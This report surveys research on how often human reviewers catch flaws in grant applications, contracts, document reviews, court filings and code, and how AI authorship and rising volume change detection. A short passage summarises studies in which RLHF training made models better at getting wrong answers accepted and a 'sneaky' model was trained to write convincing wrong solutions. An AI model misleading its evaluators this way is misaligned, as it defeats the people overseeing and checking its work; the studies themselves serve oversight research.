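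Low agreement does not mean that the reviewers missed flaws. One may have correctly identified a weak statistical plan and another an unrealistic budget. Or they may have seen the same weaknesses and disagreed about whether the idea was worth the risk. Trials that plant flaws in proposals could distinguish these possibilities, but such trials with grant reviewers are hard to find. Detection rates from medical journals are only a rough guide, because grant reviewers judge a plan with no results to check.

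AI has made it easier to submit many applications, and NIH had seen one investigator submit more than 40 in a single round. In July 2025 it announced that, from September, it would accept no more than six applications per investigator per year and would not consider any that AI had substantially developed. Neither the cap nor the 12-page limit restricts density, so an applicant could still use AI to fit more experiments and conditions into the same space.

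### Invented references at machine-learning conferences

Some AI-written flaws have already passed expert review. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, checked 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference for 2025. In January 2026 it reported finding at least 100 references to work that does not exist, spread over about 50 papers, or roughly 1% of the total. A month earlier it had reported invented references in about 50 of 300 papers under review at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference.

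GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding invented references, and it is sometimes hard to tell them from badly garbled real ones. But anyone can look up the references it listed. The NeurIPS count leaves out papers that reviewers rejected, including any they rejected over a false reference, so it does not show how often reviewers catch false references. The organisers pointed out that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's research, though a claim that depends on an invented source is unsupported.

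Unlike most of the planted errors, these flaws take no expertise to find. A reviewer only has to search for the title. At one minute each, checking 50 references would take 50 minutes, a sixth of a five-hour review, and many reviewers may assume that checking them is the author's job. Software can search much faster, but a real reference may still not support the sentence that cites it, and someone has to read the source to find out.

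## What lawyers catch in contracts and large document sets

Lawyers usually know what they are looking for before they open a contract. Many companies keep a playbook, a list of the terms they want and refuse, and the reviewer compares the contract with it item by item. A playbook might require thirty days' notice before either party can end the contract, or a limit on what the company pays if something goes wrong.

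If the contract lacks a clause that the playbook requires, the reviewer can confirm the flaw only by checking everywhere the clause might be, and a longer contract has more such places. Definitions can create a distributed flaw, which the reviewer sees only by combining separate passages. Suppose a supplier who loses the buyer's data must pay up to "the Annual Fees", and the buyer pays $10,000 a month. The buyer's lawyer might take the limit to be $120,000. But if page 2 defines Annual Fees as the fees paid so far in the calendar year, a buyer whose data is lost at the end of January can recover only $10,000. To catch this, the lawyer has to remember the definition, and even lawyers find contract language hard to remember.

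### Five short confidentiality agreements

The best-known figure for lawyers' accuracy is 85%, from a 2018 test by LawGeex, a company selling contract review software. Twenty experienced US-trained lawyers looked for issues in five non-disclosure agreements. According to Best Practice AI, the agreements came from Enron's files and were two to five pages long, 18 pages in all. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that senior academic lawyers wrote the model answers.

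The 85% is not a detection rate. Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018) explains that it is an F-measure, which combines recall, another name for the detection rate, with precision, the share of a reviewer's objections that were correct:

*F* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A lawyer with an F-measure of 85% could have found anywhere from 74% of the issues, with no incorrect objections, to all of them, with about a quarter of the objections incorrect. Scores also varied widely around the average. Legal Futures reports scores of 55% and 58% on single agreements, while the two best lawyers averaged 95%, slightly above the software's 94%.

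Lack of time was not the problem. The lawyers had four hours but took 92 minutes on average, or about five minutes a page, and the slowest finished in 156 minutes. They also had fewer distractions than usual. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the test, pointed out that none of them was rushing through an agreement while waiting for a plane.

Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting and works for a LawGeex competitor, objects in Adams Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts* that the issues were very broad. One was whether the agreement contained a non-solicitation clause, a promise not to recruit the other party's staff. A lawyer could get credit for spotting the clause without noticing that it lasted ten years. Adams also believes that the lawyers had no checklist, but the Law Gazette reports that they worked from a list of 30 issues, and Artificial Lawyer mentions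 a set of clause definitions. If they had this guidance, the test measured how well lawyers find issues they have been told to look for, in documents short enough to read twice.

### Ten procurement contracts

In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, each with a playbook and a description of the parties. They left out non-disclosure agreements because these were too short to be a serious test. Reviewers had to decide whether each contract met each standard in the playbook and identify the passage that settled the question. The majority view of a group of senior lawyers served as the answer key. This is also a vendor study, since the researchers worked for the legal software company Onit.

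| | Issues detected | Objections that were correct | Relevant passages located | Minutes per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Junior lawyers** | 84.5% | 87.6% | 54.2% | 56 |
| **Outsourced reviewers** | 82.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 201 |

Junior lawyers detected most of the issues but located only about half of the relevant passages. Some may have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason, or cited one clause when the senior lawyers had relied on another. The outsourced reviewers took almost four times as long as the junior lawyers and located more passages, but did not detect more issues.

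The test also included GPT-3.5, an early AI model. It detected 86.4% of the issues, more than either group of people, but only 53.1% of its objections were correct. A client who relied on it would have objected to many acceptable terms.

The answer key has its own weaknesses. The senior lawyers behind it averaged 43 minutes per contract, less than the people graded against it, and the key omits any flaw that most of the senior lawyers missed. They also agreed with one another less than any other group did, scoring 0.72 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect.

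The outsourced reviewers scored exactly 1 for agreement with one another. This is surprising because they missed 18% of the issues, and reviewers who make careless mistakes independently rarely make the same ones. They may have conferred, or shared a reading of the playbook that differed from the senior lawyers'. Either way, a second reviewer from the group would have caught nothing that the first had missed.

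Onit's later study of legal invoices, *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), found a similar difference between overall verdicts and details. When people checked law firms' bills against billing rules, the best reviewers judged 72% of whole invoices correctly, but the best F-measure for individual lines was 43%.

### Newer benchmarks and the question of length

Independent tests with human participants have mostly covered skills related to catching problems in documents, rather than that skill itself. LawNext's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) describes the Vals Legal AI Report, which compared four AI products with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks, such as extracting information from documents and answering questions about them. In tasks like these, lawyers know from the question what to look for.

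LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports that lawyers in a LegalBenchmarks.ai test produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer reached 70% and the best AI model 73.3%, which is probably a difference of one draft in 30. The result suggests that reviewers should expect problems in many first drafts, whether a lawyer or an AI wrote them, but it does not show how many of those problems reviewers would catch.

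A lawyer who notices a missing term must also judge what its absence means for the client. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested lawyers, law students and laypeople on contract language from three disputes, and lawyers predicted how to fill the gaps nearly 60% of the time. They did much better than the other groups on two disputes and worse on the third.

Two benchmarks built for AI models could also provide a better test of lawyers. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) uses AI to plant thousands of flaws in contracts, and *ContractEval* (2025) covers 41 categories of contract risk. Giving the same contracts to lawyers would show what share of the known flaws they catch.

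None of these studies varied the length of a contract while keeping its flaws the same. The 85% for short non-disclosure agreements and the junior lawyers' F-measure of 86% on procurement contracts come from tests with different lawyers, issues and scoring rules, so the similar scores could hide a large effect of length.

Martin and colleagues do not give page counts, but contract length had a rough upper limit because one of the models they tested could handle only about 16,000 tokens at once, or roughly 12,000 English words, including the playbook and instructions. The lawyers in the LawGeex test spent about five minutes on each page. At that pace, a junior lawyer would get through 11 pages in 56 minutes. If the procurement contracts were longer than that on average, the junior lawyers read them faster without an obvious loss of accuracy, perhaps because a playbook lets a reviewer skim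 clauses that no standard mentions. Skimming is riskier when one of those clauses changes the meaning of another.

### The same 5,000 documents, read again

Document reviews in litigation are much larger, and in some of them several teams read the same material. When a court or government agency demands documents from a company, lawyers sort through its emails and files to decide which ones are responsive, meaning that they fall within the request. This differs from finding flaws because the reviewer usually judges each document separately and does not have to check whether one contradicts another. Still, these reviews show how reliably trained people apply a written standard to a lot of text.

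*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) studied a document review from Verizon's purchase of the telecoms company MCI, in which 225 lawyers sorted 1.6 million items over four months at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reread a random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the earlier decisions. The lawyers had marked 488 of the documents responsive. Of these, Team A marked 238 (49%) responsive and Team B marked 263 (54%).

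Team A marked 1,209 documents responsive, about two and a half times as many as the original lawyers, yet left out half of the documents those lawyers had marked. If the two groups had differed only in how readily they marked a document, Team A's list should have contained nearly all of the original one. Scored against the original decisions, the two new teams had sensitivities (*d′*) of 0.76 and 0.74, compared with 1.28 for the hypothetical reviewer who objected to half of all sound pull requests.

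Overall agreement was 76% for Team A and 72% for Team B, below the 90% that marking every document as not responsive would have produced.

When two teams disagree about a document, either at least one team is wrong or the request was too vague to have a right answer, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Oot, who was both a senior Verizon litigator and one of the researchers, therefore ruled on the 1,487 documents on which the two new teams disagreed. He rejected about three-quarters of the markings that only one team had made. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, recalculated the teams' results using his rulings and the decisions on which the teams had agreed. Team A's detection rate rose from 49% to 77%, and Team B's from 54% to 84%.

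No reviewer had changed any decision. The higher figures are probably inflated, because their key counts a document as not responsive whenever both teams passed over it, and so omits any responsive documents that both missed. The lower figures come from counting every decision by 225 lawyers as correct, including any they made when tired or unsure. A published detection rate for this kind of work therefore means little unless readers know who wrote the key. Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for a company that offered litigation review services, also found low agreement among several teams.

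### Emails about shredding and fantasy football

Grossman and Cormack's own analysis used a stronger answer key. In a 2009 research exercise, law students and professional reviewers judged whether sampled Enron emails and attachments were relevant to mock legal requests. Competing research teams could appeal any decision, and a senior lawyer settled each appeal. The percentages below are estimates for the full collection of 836,165 documents.

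| Subject of request | Reviewers | Detection rate | Marked documents that were responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepay transactions** | Law students | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| **Transactions under an accounting rule** | Law students | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| **Financial forecasts** | Professionals | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| **Destroying or keeping documents** | Professionals | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| **Fantasy football and gambling** | Professionals | 79.0% | 89.0% |

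Professional reviewers found 79% of the responsive documents on football but only 25% of those on financial forecasts. The subject seems to have mattered at least as much as the reviewers' qualifications. An email about football is easy to recognise, but it can be hard to tell whether a remark about next quarter's sales is a serious forecast.

The students in the first row had a low false alarm rate, even though only 5% of the documents they marked were responsive. The published figures imply that only about 2,500 documents in the whole collection were responsive to that request. The students found 76% of them, so they would have marked about 38,000 documents in all. About 36,000 of those would be false alarms, which is only about 4% of the documents that were not responsive. When reviewers are looking for something rare, even a small false alarm rate produces many more wrong objections than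 right ones.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 documents that the professionals had missed on two of the subjects. They judged that 65% were plainly responsive, 31% involved a misunderstanding of the instructions and 4% were debatable. In one email, the writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., but a reviewer had decided that it was unrelated to destroying documents. Cormack had a stake in the result because his university had entered one of the two software-assisted teams in the comparison. The sample also included only documents that one of those teams had found and the senior lawyer had ruled responsive, so it leaves out many debatable cases. Even so, vague instructions don't easily explain errors like the shredding email.

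The reviewers' samples contained a higher proportion of responsive documents than the full collection. Grossman and Cormack suspect that people reading all 836,165 documents would have done worse because of boredom and fatigue. That is plausible, but neither litigation study tested whether reviewers find a smaller share of responsive documents as the number of documents grows.

Lawyers can also be badly wrong about how much they have found. Roitblat and colleagues describe a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which legal teams searched about 40,000 documents about a train that had failed to stop at the end of the line. The teams thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the true figure was about 20%. They searched by keyword, and the two sides used different words. The victims' side referred to an "accident", while the railway called it "the unfortunate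 incident".

### Invented cases in court filings

Some AI-written legal briefs cite court decisions that do not exist, a flaw lawyers can check for without judging relevance. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. Some came from people representing themselves, but others came from lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file. Lawyers often said they had not checked carefully because they lacked time.

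Longer briefs are more likely to contain a faulty citation even if the AI system's error rate stays the same. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to successive free versions of ChatGPT and found that 6.57% of the citations from GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, were invented or had the wrong case name. At that rate, if errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one faulty citation, and a brief with 40 has a 93% chance. The newer models also cited more cases per document than the older ones, and more obscure cases, which take longer to verify.

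Opposing lawyers also sometimes miss invented cases, even though exposing one could help them win. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal over a fall on a pavement, in which the injured woman's brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented the law in ten others. Neither the landowner's lawyer nor the city's had told the court. The city's lawyer said she had concentrated on the part of the brief about the city. In a California case, the opposing lawyers learned of the invented citations only after the court had raised the matter.

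These cases show that a filing can get past several legally trained readers without anyone looking up its sources, but not that lawyers are bad at recognising an invented case once they look it up. Careless citation also predates AI. Liu and colleagues report in their blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that their AI checker found more than ten citation typos in appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, including a volume number of 216 that should have been 276.

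The number of known cases is rising quickly. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to the company Vaquill (2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The rise could come from less careful checking by lawyers, wider use of AI or more suspicious judges.

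The database also omits many filings. Charlotin notes that it does not cover every false citation, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that decisions by US state trial courts, which hear most cases, rarely reach the legal database Westlaw. The listed lawyers may also not be typical. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the great majority of those lawyers worked alone or in small firms. Larger firms may check more thoroughly, or have staff who catch the errors before filing.

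Like the count of invented references at NeurIPS, the database leaves out errors that someone caught in time, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Suppose lawyers filed 2,000 briefs with invented cases, and courts noticed 1,000 of them, which the database then listed. The lawyers' miss rate would be 50% if AI systems had produced 4,000 such drafts, but 1% if they had produced 200,000.

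## How AI authorship changes what reviewers miss

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from work that people wrote. Some of the reasons for missed flaws lie with the reader, so they should apply to AI-written work too. Whoever wrote the work, a reviewer with one hour for 800 lines has four and a half seconds per line, and a limit stated on page 4 is easy to forget by page 22. But AI authorship could also lower detection, because AI text reads well even where it is wrong and reviewers may defer to a source that is usually right. If good AI work contains few errors, reviewers may also miss a larger share of them, as people do when they search for rare things.

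### Fluent text with errors in it

Reviewers of human work can treat careless writing as a warning sign. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of grant applications have a serious flaw, and that careless writing appears in 60% of the flawed applications and 15% of the sound ones. A carelessly written application then has a 50% chance of being flawed and a tidy one about 11%, so a busy reviewer can focus on the careless ones. If every applicant has an AI system polish the text, all the applications look tidy and each has a 20% chance of being flawed, so the writing no longer helps reviewers decide which to check closely. This matters only if reviewers were using careless writing as a sign in the first place.

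Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested how well people catch errors in AI-written reasoning. They gave 24 working adults, many of them in analytical jobs, 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. Each question came with an answer from ChatGPT that set out its reasoning and ended in a yes or no. In seven of the answers, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and they divided them into thirds by length. The table gives the estimates from their statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

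| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers rejected** | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| **Correct answers rejected** | 29% (15–47%) | 19% (12–28%) | 21% (7–46%) |

Participants rejected correct and incorrect short answers at about the same rate, so their verdicts on short answers were no better than chance. Youden's index comes to −0.04 for short answers, 0.35 for medium ones and 0.10 for long ones.

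Friedman and colleagues predicted that people would do best with medium-length answers, but their experiment is too small to confirm this. The seven wrong answers were split across three length groups, with two or three in each, and the intervals overlap. Each question also came with only one answer, so the medium group may have contained the easiest errors. A "long" answer was at most 150 words, less than half a page, so the experiment can't show how detection changes between a two-page plan and a twenty-page one.

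At every length, participants missed about half to three-quarters of the wrong conclusions, even though they knew their task was to judge whether each answer was correct and the sound reasoning was directly above. The study had no human-written text for comparison, so fluency may not be the reason.

A much larger experiment shows how much detection depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table and one sentence giving a figure for one year and category of emissions. The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, imitating errors language models had made on the same task.

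Participants caught 82% of the spelling and digit errors and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the conceptual errors, where the figure was in the right place in the table but conflicted with one of the definitions shown on the screen.

Deference to the AI doesn't easily explain the 31%. In another table, the suggested figure was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Seeing why it was correct required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. People who simply trusted the AI would have accepted both figures, so many participants probably misunderstood the rules. Only four of the seven scored tables contained an error, so each percentage depends on very few examples.

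If AI systems make fewer slips than people do, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors even when they work just as carefully, because they catch slips more often than conceptual errors. At Beck and colleagues' rates, a reviewer would catch 72% of the errors in a hypothetical human draft with eight digit errors and two conceptual ones, but only 41% in an AI draft with two digit errors and eight conceptual ones.

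Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Their evaluators had a few minutes to judge each answer. Training raised the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and by 18 on programming tasks, but it did not make the models better at either task. The models were small by current standards, and replications with newer ones are hard to find.

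*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, describes how Kirchner and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to give reasoning that people or smaller models could check accurately. In the same work, Kirchner's team also trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that looked convincing. How easily people can catch a model's errors therefore depends partly on what its developers reward, so a detection rate measured with one model may not hold for another.

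### Deferring to a source that is usually right

Someone who has used a good AI system for months has reason to expect its next answer to be right. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested whether people with this expectation can still spot wrong answers. They gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, read an answer written by GPT-4 and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

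Half of the participants also received research guidance written by the same model. They got 73% of the questions right, and the other half got 74%. A person who accepted every AI answer without reading it would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours of research.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

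That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. A participant who finds no contradiction should then be 79% confident, even if the answer is wrong. But confidence in one wrong answer in five would drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 63%. In the experiment, it rose. Participants may have overestimated how much their searches would reveal, or overweighted anything that agreed with the AI, which is the confirmation bias in the paper's title. But the AI was wrong on only 12 questions, and the easiest sources to find for some of these may also have been misleading. The participants were not specialists, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts might show less bias.

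Earlier research had seemed more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants did best when they sent the model no messages. They averaged 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was not.

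Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%, while the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Using the model's answers in place of guesses would raise the person's score to 82%, even if they never found a fault in the model's reasoning. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

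The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because people would also have sent more messages about harder questions. In a second task, which used stories too long to read in the time allowed, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. People couldn't have relied on their own knowledge in that task, so some of the benefit Bowman and colleagues found may have been real.

In a further experiment, 192 people discussed questions freely with a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it 69%. Others first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that these arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. They may have helped people reject some wrong answers but also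 made them doubt some right ones.

People can also trust an AI system too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same information. They could judge the cases for themselves, whereas most of the freelancers had little basis for disagreeing with GPT-4 about surgery. A reviewer of a long AI proposal may be able to judge one chapter for themselves, as the radiologists could, but have little basis for disagreeing with the next.

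Reviewers also object less when objecting takes more effort. Beck and colleagues made half of their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. In signal detection terms, the extra work made their criterion for rejecting a figure stricter. Code review has a similar imbalance, since approving a pull request takes one click and objecting usually means writing an explanation.

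Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, also accepted more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference.

### Experiments with human and AI labels

None of these experiments shows whether people would have treated the same text differently if they had believed a person wrote it. To find out, researchers give everyone the same work and change only the label saying whether a person or an AI wrote it.

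In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. The exercise listed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposed grade too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

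| | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposed grade too harsh** | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| **Proposed grade too lenient** | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected overly harsh proposed grades less fully when they thought the grades came from an AI system. The researchers describe the gap as 22% larger after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, while the raw averages differ by 14%. For overly lenient grades, the AI label had no statistically significant effect, but that estimate is much less precise.

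The researchers attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI system as competent when it was strict. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations. They also asked for these ratings after the teachers had chosen a grade, so the ratings may partly be justifications of that choice.

An AI usually presents its proposal as good work, so an error in the proposal is more like the lenient grade than the harsh one. The harsh grade is closer to a case where an AI reviewer wrongly criticises sound work and a person has to decide whether to overrule the criticism.

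In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues had 385 programmers review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. The researchers varied the complexity of the code, whether the revision was correct, and whether a label credited a person or an AI system. Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

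This result strengthens the case that reviewers miss more when the material is denser, although it concerns a revision to one piece of code, not a long proposal. It also suggests that reviewers would find complex AI-written code about as difficult if a colleague had written it. A small effect of the authorship label could still have gone unnoticed.

In surveys, programmers say they are more cautious about approving AI-written code than human-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would withhold approval from AI work, compared with 19.4% for human work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they were to accept, without asking for an explanation, revisions that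 had passed automated tests. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 were less willing to accept the AI version than the human one, and 21 were more willing. The wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated the difference, according to the paper.

People may overstate their caution when asked in a survey to compare human and AI work directly. They may also be more cautious with a whole pull request, which someone will have to maintain, than with one small revision. Rahman and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments that did find effects of authorship. In one, 37 students accepted machine-labelled pull requests slightly less often, though being stricter with AI work doesn't by itself make a reviewer more accurate. In the other, 28 students put more effort into checking code, and did better, when they knew that a language model had written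 it.

### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe and others suggest that when targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and need more evidence before reporting one.

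Needing more evidence before objecting can be reasonable, because under the rule that Peh and colleagues give, the threshold for objecting should rise as flaws become rarer. Every row below describes a reviewer with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.81, the same as reviewer A in the earlier example, who sets the threshold to make as few wrong verdicts as possible.

| Share of proposals with a flaw | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flawed proposals approved per 1,000 reviewed |
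|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 18% | 91 |
| 20% | 56% | 5% | 89 |
| 5% | 24% | 0.6% | 38 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.03% | 9 |

When 1% of proposals are flawed, this reviewer approves almost everything, including 95% of the flawed proposals. Fewer flawed proposals get through than before because there are fewer of them. But if the AI system also produced ten times as many proposals, about 95 flawed ones would get through, slightly more than at the start.

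The calculation assumes that missing a flaw is no worse than rejecting sound work. If missing a flaw is 99 times as bad, the best threshold when 1% of proposals are flawed is the same as in the top row. The reviewer would then catch 82% of the flawed proposals and wrongly reject 18% of the sound ones. Few teams would tolerate about 22 false objections for every real catch, and a reviewer under that pressure may drift back towards approving everything.

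Tests of the low-prevalence effect with AI-written text are hard to find. Beck and colleagues came closest. They first showed one group three correct figures and the other group three wrong ones, which made no difference to how well participants judged the next seven. But four of those seven contained errors, so neither group was looking for something rare. Wrong answers were also common in Friedman and colleagues' experiment (47%) and in the one with freelancers (25%).

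Errors in real AI work can be much rarer than in these experiments. Only 6.57% of GPT-5.1's legal citations were invented or had the wrong case name, and 1.7% of AI agents' pull requests had a description that seriously mismatched the code. If the effect applies to reading as it does to images, the experiments overstate how many errors reviewers catch in everyday work.

Telling people to expect errors might help. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told to expect errors later said they had noticed some in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. These figures measure whether people remembered noticing any errors, not what share they caught. The clinician in *FindTheFlaws* who agreed with the AI less after hearing that it did poorly may likewise have become more willing to object without getting better at finding errors.

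### Authors' notes and AI summaries

AI coding agents usually submit a change with a summary of what they did, and reviewers read the summary before the code. The best-known evidence on such notes comes from the Cisco study, in which programmers added comments explaining the change to reviewers in about 15% of 2,500 reviews. According to AgileConnection, reviewers found "barely any defects compared to reviews without author preparation" in these cases.

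The study offers two opposite explanations. Programmers who explain their code have to reread it, so they may find and fix defects before review. Or the notes may narrow the reviewer's attention. If a note says that a line calls a certain function, the reviewer may check only that it does, without considering whether that call is correct.

To decide between them, the researchers read 300 randomly chosen reviews with notes, which would be most of the roughly 375 in the study. They found many cases of reviewers disputing the notes or considering effects elsewhere in the code, and concluded that the notes helped.

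That check shows that at least some reviewers still thought about changes that had notes. It can't show how many defects reviewers missed, because they don't discuss defects they haven't noticed. It also doesn't rule out a third explanation, that careful programmers write more notes and make fewer mistakes. Planting the same defects in changes with and without notes would separate these possibilities.

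The favourable explanation is weaker for an AI summary. If the researchers are right, the benefit at Cisco came from rereading. An AI agent can write a fluent summary without rechecking its work. A developer can tell the agent to check its work before submitting it, and any defects it fixes are a real gain, but that gain would be the same without a summary.

The unfavourable explanation applies to AI summaries at least as much as to human notes. In the shop example, the discount should have gone to membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. If the agent has not detected the error, its summary will probably state that levels 2 to 4 get 10% off. A reviewer who reads that and then sees a line comparing the membership level with 2 may take the line as confirmation. If the agent has misunderstood the task itself, its summary and code will match, so comparing them will not reveal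 the misunderstanding.

The research guidance in the freelancers' experiment is a related case, because GPT-4 wrote it to help people check GPT-4's own answers. It suggested six points to look into for each question. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions, and 55% of those the model had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants who received the guidance did no better than the others, and in the first of two waves they did slightly worse. Some said they checked each point in turn and accepted the answer when nothing conflicted with it.

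Those participants were judging answers in fields they mostly didn't know, and a programmer reviewing familiar code should be better able to think of questions that the summary leaves out. As a simple precaution, reviewers could read the task first, then the code, and only then the summary. This would take longer, because a good summary saves them from working out how the parts of a change fit together. No one seems to have measured whether reading in this order catches more flaws.

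## What happens to code review when AI multiplies the volume

A programmer reviewing one long change has to divide the available time among its lines, but one with a queue of changes can also approve some with barely a look or leave them to an automated reviewer. Experiments that give each participant a single change can't show how often reviewers do this, so the evidence comes from company records, public code repositories and surveys.

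### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied internal records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year, using AI tools that the company provided without limits. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

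The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Their median length also rose from 35 lines to 61. After the announcement, AI-authored pull requests had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for the rest.

The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. If developers review as much code as they write, at 200 lines an hour, they would have needed about 6 hours of review a week in early 2025 and more than 14 in April 2026. The estimate for early 2025 matches the six hours a week in a survey cited by Czerwonka and colleagues. The study by He and colleagues did not measure reading time, but if reviewers had spent the same number of hours on the larger volume of code, a detection rate of 50% would have fallen to about 25%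 under the random-search model.

The reviewers handled different changes differently. The table shows the share of pull requests that received each kind of human review, and the corresponding counts if 100 pull requests at the start grew to 310 at the end.

| | Share at start | Share at end | Number at start | Number at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human review with a comment** | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
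| **Human review without a comment** | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| **No human review** | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

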